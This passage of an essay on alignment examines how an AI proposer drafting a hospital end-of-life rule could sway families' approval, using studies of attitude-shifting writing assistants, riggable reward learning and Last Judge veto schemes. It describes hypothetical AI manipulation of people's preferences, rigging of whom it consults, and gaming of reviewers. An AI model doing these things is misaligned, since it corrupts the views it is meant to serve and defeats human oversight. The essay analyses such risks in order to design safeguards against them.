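The experiment measured how a text comes across to strangers, which isn't quite the same as whether it misstates what the writer believes. A hesitant writer may have understated a firm opinion. The participants also had little at stake, and a daughter would probably read a rule about her dying father more carefully. Still, the results raise doubts about any process in which an AI drafts a statement of someone's values and that person edits it until satisfied, as in the moral graph experiment.

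AI text can also change what people think. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarises two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about social issues while a biased AI suggested how to continue their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. In interviews, 19 people watched replays of their own sessions with an opinionated assistant and described their thinking. They had shifted from retrieving ideas from memory to judging and elaborating on the AI's ideas. Families who are handed a finished draft start by responding to the AI's ideas in the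 same way. If the hospitals asked families for their views first, the hospitals would at least have a record of what families thought before they saw the AI's wording.

It is hard to say which of a person's changing views an AI should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing, which is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing is worth +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at the time, will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Before his conversion Bob would want the AI never to show him the theories, but afterwards he would want it to show them every time.

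Most readers will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone isn't enough to distinguish corruption from education. They compare eight definitions of what it means to serve someone like Bob. Each either risks influence he might not want or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. Extrapolated volition, which they classify as picking out one set of preferences as correct, also runs into trouble when a man wants above all to be a poet but would be miserable as one, because an AI that serves his ambition will cause him to lose it.

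One of the eight definitions resembles a ratification rule, allowing the AI to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. The hospitals could likewise adopt a rule only if both families who have studied the draft and families who have just learned of it support the rule. That would protect people from being talked into a rule, but it could also block one that people like only once they understand it.

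Recent proofs about assistance games mostly leave out this difficulty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an AI who play many rounds together. The human's preferences may differ from round to round, but their sequence is fixed before play begins. Under that assumption, the pair can learn to do at least about 63% as well as the best fixed joint strategy. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false.

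If her preferences can instead depend on earlier rounds, the guarantee fails. In some games where she has three possible preferences and two possible actions, the pair falls short of the best strategy by at least a sixth of a point per round, out of a possible one, however long they play. This result assumes that an adversary picks the most awkward preferences, which families reading a draft don't do. But the optimality proof still doesn't cover a proposer whose earlier drafts have changed its readers' preferences.

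### Choosing whom to ask

An AI that can influence answers may also have a motive to do so. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues study agents that are still learning their goal while they act on it. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever answer it gets. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it will ask its mother.

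Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable, because the child's own actions change which goal it can expect to end up with. The child would ask its mother even if asking carried a penalty of 1, because 9 is still more than 1. Yet asking her is worse by the standards of both careers, since the penalty is the same whichever one it adopts. In a simulated version where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either parent and went straight for the banker's money.

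Learning is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the goal it expects to learn on average. Suppose the child thinks each parent is equally likely to say either career, whatever the other says. Then it has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. But its choice of parent can still decide the outcome, because the parents may disagree. Learning is uninfluenceable only if the right goal depends on facts that the agent's actions can't alter. This would be true if the parents had already agreed on a career and asking either of them revealed it.

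The AI in a basic assistance game has no reason to rig anything, because its payoff depends on preferences that were settled before it acted. A proposer that treats whatever families approve as its goal is more like the child. If the comfort rule is the easiest to carry out, the proposer has a reason to consult the ward where families are most exhausted by treatment, or to word the draft so that the rule sounds kind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Ratification with repeated revision could easily be such a process.

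Their remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't affect. If we tell an AI to pursue whatever goal we will have written in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If we tell it to pursue the goal we would have written had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the note, because a forged note is no evidence of what we would have written. For the hospitals, the equivalent is what families would have wanted if they had never dealt with the AI. Families who haven't seen the draft can't vote on it, but they can say what they would want in particular cases, and the hospitals can compare those answers with the draft.

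### Fresh readers and fewer attempts

The simplest way to keep the vote separate is to let some families comment and others vote. If the hospitals can recruit 400 families, they might ask 300 for comments and save 100 for the vote. The vote then has a margin of error of about ten percentage points instead of five, and each rejected draft uses up a panel of voters. Fresh readers may also reject a rule because of a misunderstanding that the first group cleared up months earlier.

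This arrangement stops the AI from fitting its draft to particular voters, but the AI can still fit it to weaknesses that all the families share. If it has learned from the first 300 families that "allowing a natural death" draws fewer objections than "withdrawing treatment", the phrase will probably work on the other 100 too. A holdout set exposes chance patterns because they are unlikely to appear in both groups, but it doesn't expose blind spots that both groups share.

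The hospitals could hold back some questions for the final vote, as well as some people. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about misalignment detectors, argues that some signals are better used in training and others kept in reserve, and that how well developers can still measure alignment depends on what they don't train on. Families might comment on predicted cases about ventilators and antibiotics, while the final panel votes after seeing cases about sedation that no family has discussed with the AI. The AI would then have to write its rule on sedation without the families' help.

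Limiting resubmissions takes less work. If reviewers miss 20% of wrong drafts, a proposer that writes only wrong drafts has a 49% chance of getting one approved in three attempts and a 59% chance in four. Yudkowsky's figure of about three attempts would keep that risk just under 50%. But the limit could also end a project whose fourth draft would have been right. Approval is also least reliable on the last attempt, because families who hate present practice and know there won't be another draft may approve one they would otherwise have sent back. A fresh panel that doesn't know the number of earlier drafts would feel less pressure to approve.

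### One bit from a judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge is a fresh reader who can say only "go" or "stop". Arbital describes an especially strict version in which a "stop" might set off explosives in the judge's room, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no.

The precaution is so drastic because programmers who know why the judge rejected a result can use the reasons to find the bug or to steer the result towards their own tastes, and people outside the project may be unable to tell which they did. Arbital calls this the trade-off between debugging and moral hazard, where the hazard is the temptation to override an outcome merely because one dislikes it. Letting the judge say only "stop" removes that temptation, but it also withholds the information programmers need to find the bug. If a judge rejected the hospitals' draft because staff switched off a ventilator while the son was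 an hour away, but couldn't give that reason, the engineers might spend a month rewriting the clause on antibiotics.

How to weigh the trade-off depends on who is reviewing and whether they can change their minds later. Families who comment on a hospital rule are mostly protecting their own interests, and the hospitals can amend the rule next year, so it makes sense to hear their reasons. A handful of programmers who preview the permanent values of a very powerful AI face much more temptation and can do much more damage by giving in to it, so a single yes or no from them may be enough.

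A single judge can also be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines a future that takes individual volition so literally that it lets infants develop into something other than ordinary humans, because becoming human is not part of an infant's own psychology. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads scholarly justifications, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get ten correct answers. The justifications could also persuade the judge, even though they are part of the outcome he is supposed to be testing.

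### A vote by extrapolated contributors

Arbital also describes a check in which no living person sees the outcome. Its purpose is to reassure people who help build the AI and fear that most of humanity, even after reflection, would permit something monstrous, such as enslaving artificial people.

1. The AI extrapolates what everyone on Earth would want, as though nobody were going to check the result. If any extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI deletes the worry.
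2. It extrapolates what the project's contributors would want, weighted by their contributions, and gives them a single vote for or against the first result. They can't make corrections.
3. If they vote against it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too.
4. If they reject the fallback as well, the AI shuts down safely.

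The AI deletes the worry because people who expect a check may trim their wishes to pass it. The contributors would then shape the result without voting no, and their approval would show only that everyone else had guessed what they would accept. For a similar reason, the AI removes any thought the contributors have that the fallback might suit them better. They judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

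Like the envelope, this requires the AI to ask what would have happened without the influence. The hospitals can't remove a worry from anyone's mind, but they could imitate parts of the procedure by having the AI finish its draft before it knows who will vote, and by asking voters whether the rule is acceptable rather than whether a better one might come along.

The contributors' vote has a political drawback, because it gives the people who built and funded the AI a say that nobody else has. It is also a technically doubtful check, because if the AI's method of extrapolating people is faulty, the fault may affect both the result and the voters who are supposed to catch it.

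Thomas Cederborg develops this second doubt in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, which considers giving an off switch to an extrapolated person. Suppose the designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve, but misunderstand what kind of thing a human mind is. They produce something that derives from Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. It understands exactly what went wrong and knows that it was never human. It feels uncomfortable about vetoing anything that humans have started, so it approves a terrible AI. Steve can't see the problem, and the AI has no reason to treat it as one.

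One might require the extrapolated judge to endorse the procedure that produced it. Cederborg argues that this requirement could make matters worse by selecting for judges who don't notice the procedure's flaws. If the AI's goal relies on the same mistaken assumption as the procedure, those flaws are the most important ones for the judge to notice.

The example of Steve doesn't count against a living reviewer who reads the draft for himself, which is apparently what Yudkowsky had in mind for the Last Judge. Another of Cederborg's scenarios counts against any veto. If the judge keeps saying no, a team may reasonably but wrongly decide that it is malfunctioning, and disable it because a rival is about to launch something worse. Hospital managers might reach the same conclusion about a consultation after repeated rejections. Cederborg objects only to relying on such a judge, not to having one.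 He compares it to a seatbelt, which would be extremely dangerous for a driver who thought it offered complete protection in a crash.

### Review that informs and stops

All these precautions are based on the assumption that advice and approval should come from different people or at different times. Peer review doesn't separate them. Referees explain what is wrong with a paper, the author revises it, and the same referees can still recommend rejection. Few scientists think journals would improve if referees had to choose between explaining their objections and recommending rejection.

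Two features of peer review let referees test a paper they helped revise. Rejection is binding, because the author can't then publish the paper in that journal. The results also come from experiments the referees didn't design, so the referees aren't merely approving their own ideas. The hospital draft could have both features. It draws on patient records, law and medical ethics as well as on comments. If the families' comments changed 15 of its 400 clauses, nobody adjusted the other 385 to suit those comments, so a vote on those 385 by the families who commented is nearly as good a test as a vote by strangers.

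People can end up about equally confident in an approved draft whether or not the reviewers commented on it first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a draft has a 50% chance of being right, and that reviewers who have never commented on it approve 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. Their approval raises the chance to 82%. Now suppose the reviewers comment first, and their comments improve the draft so much that it has a 75% chance of being right. The draft also contains what they asked for, so they approve 95% of right drafts and 60% of wrong ones. Their approval raises the chance to 83%.

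| Process | Before the vote | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments, then a vote | 50% | 82% | 11% |
| Comments, then a vote by the same people | 75% | 83% | 27% |
| Comments, then a vote by fresh reviewers | 75% | 93% | 27% |

The community that consults people and then asks the same people to vote ends up about as confident in its draft as the one that never consults, and its draft is more likely to be right before the vote. Most of its confidence comes from better drafting, since the vote adds only eight points. Rejection is still strong evidence, because a draft that people reject even after it was revised to address their criticisms probably has something wrong with it. In this example, a "no" from the people who commented lowers the chance that the draft is right exactly as much as a "no" from fresh reviewers. A combined step can therefore still stop bad drafts,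 but its approval is weaker evidence than approval from fresh reviewers who don't share the commenters' blind spots.

Machine-learning practice gives this view some support. The post on misalignment detectors acknowledges that developers routinely use earlier test scores to decide what to try next. It says that models can overfit to the test this way, but that in practice this is much less of a problem than training on the test directly. One commenter adds that training and testing don't have to be kept apart. Bringing them closer together may be worth it if it makes enough of the resulting models good, even though passing the test then means less. The table shows the same tradeoff, with comments raising the first column but weakening the vote.

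The exchange is a bad one if the proposer learns to satisfy reviewers without fixing the draft. If reviewers approved 95% of wrong drafts as well as 95% of right ones, their approval would leave the chance that a draft is right at 75%, and any improvement would have come from the drafting alone. Peer review has some protection against this because a referee can check a calculation or ask for the data, though authors can still submit a rejected paper to one journal after another. Families can check a draft only against their own judgment, which the draft may already have changed.

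A vote by the families who helped to write it would be enough for a rule about visiting hours, which the hospitals could change within a week. Nobody can undo switching off a ventilator for the patient, so a rule about that would be worth recruiting a second panel. The families who commented could keep their veto, since their "no" is as informative as anyone's. The new panel could vote separately after seeing cases the AI had never discussed with anyone.
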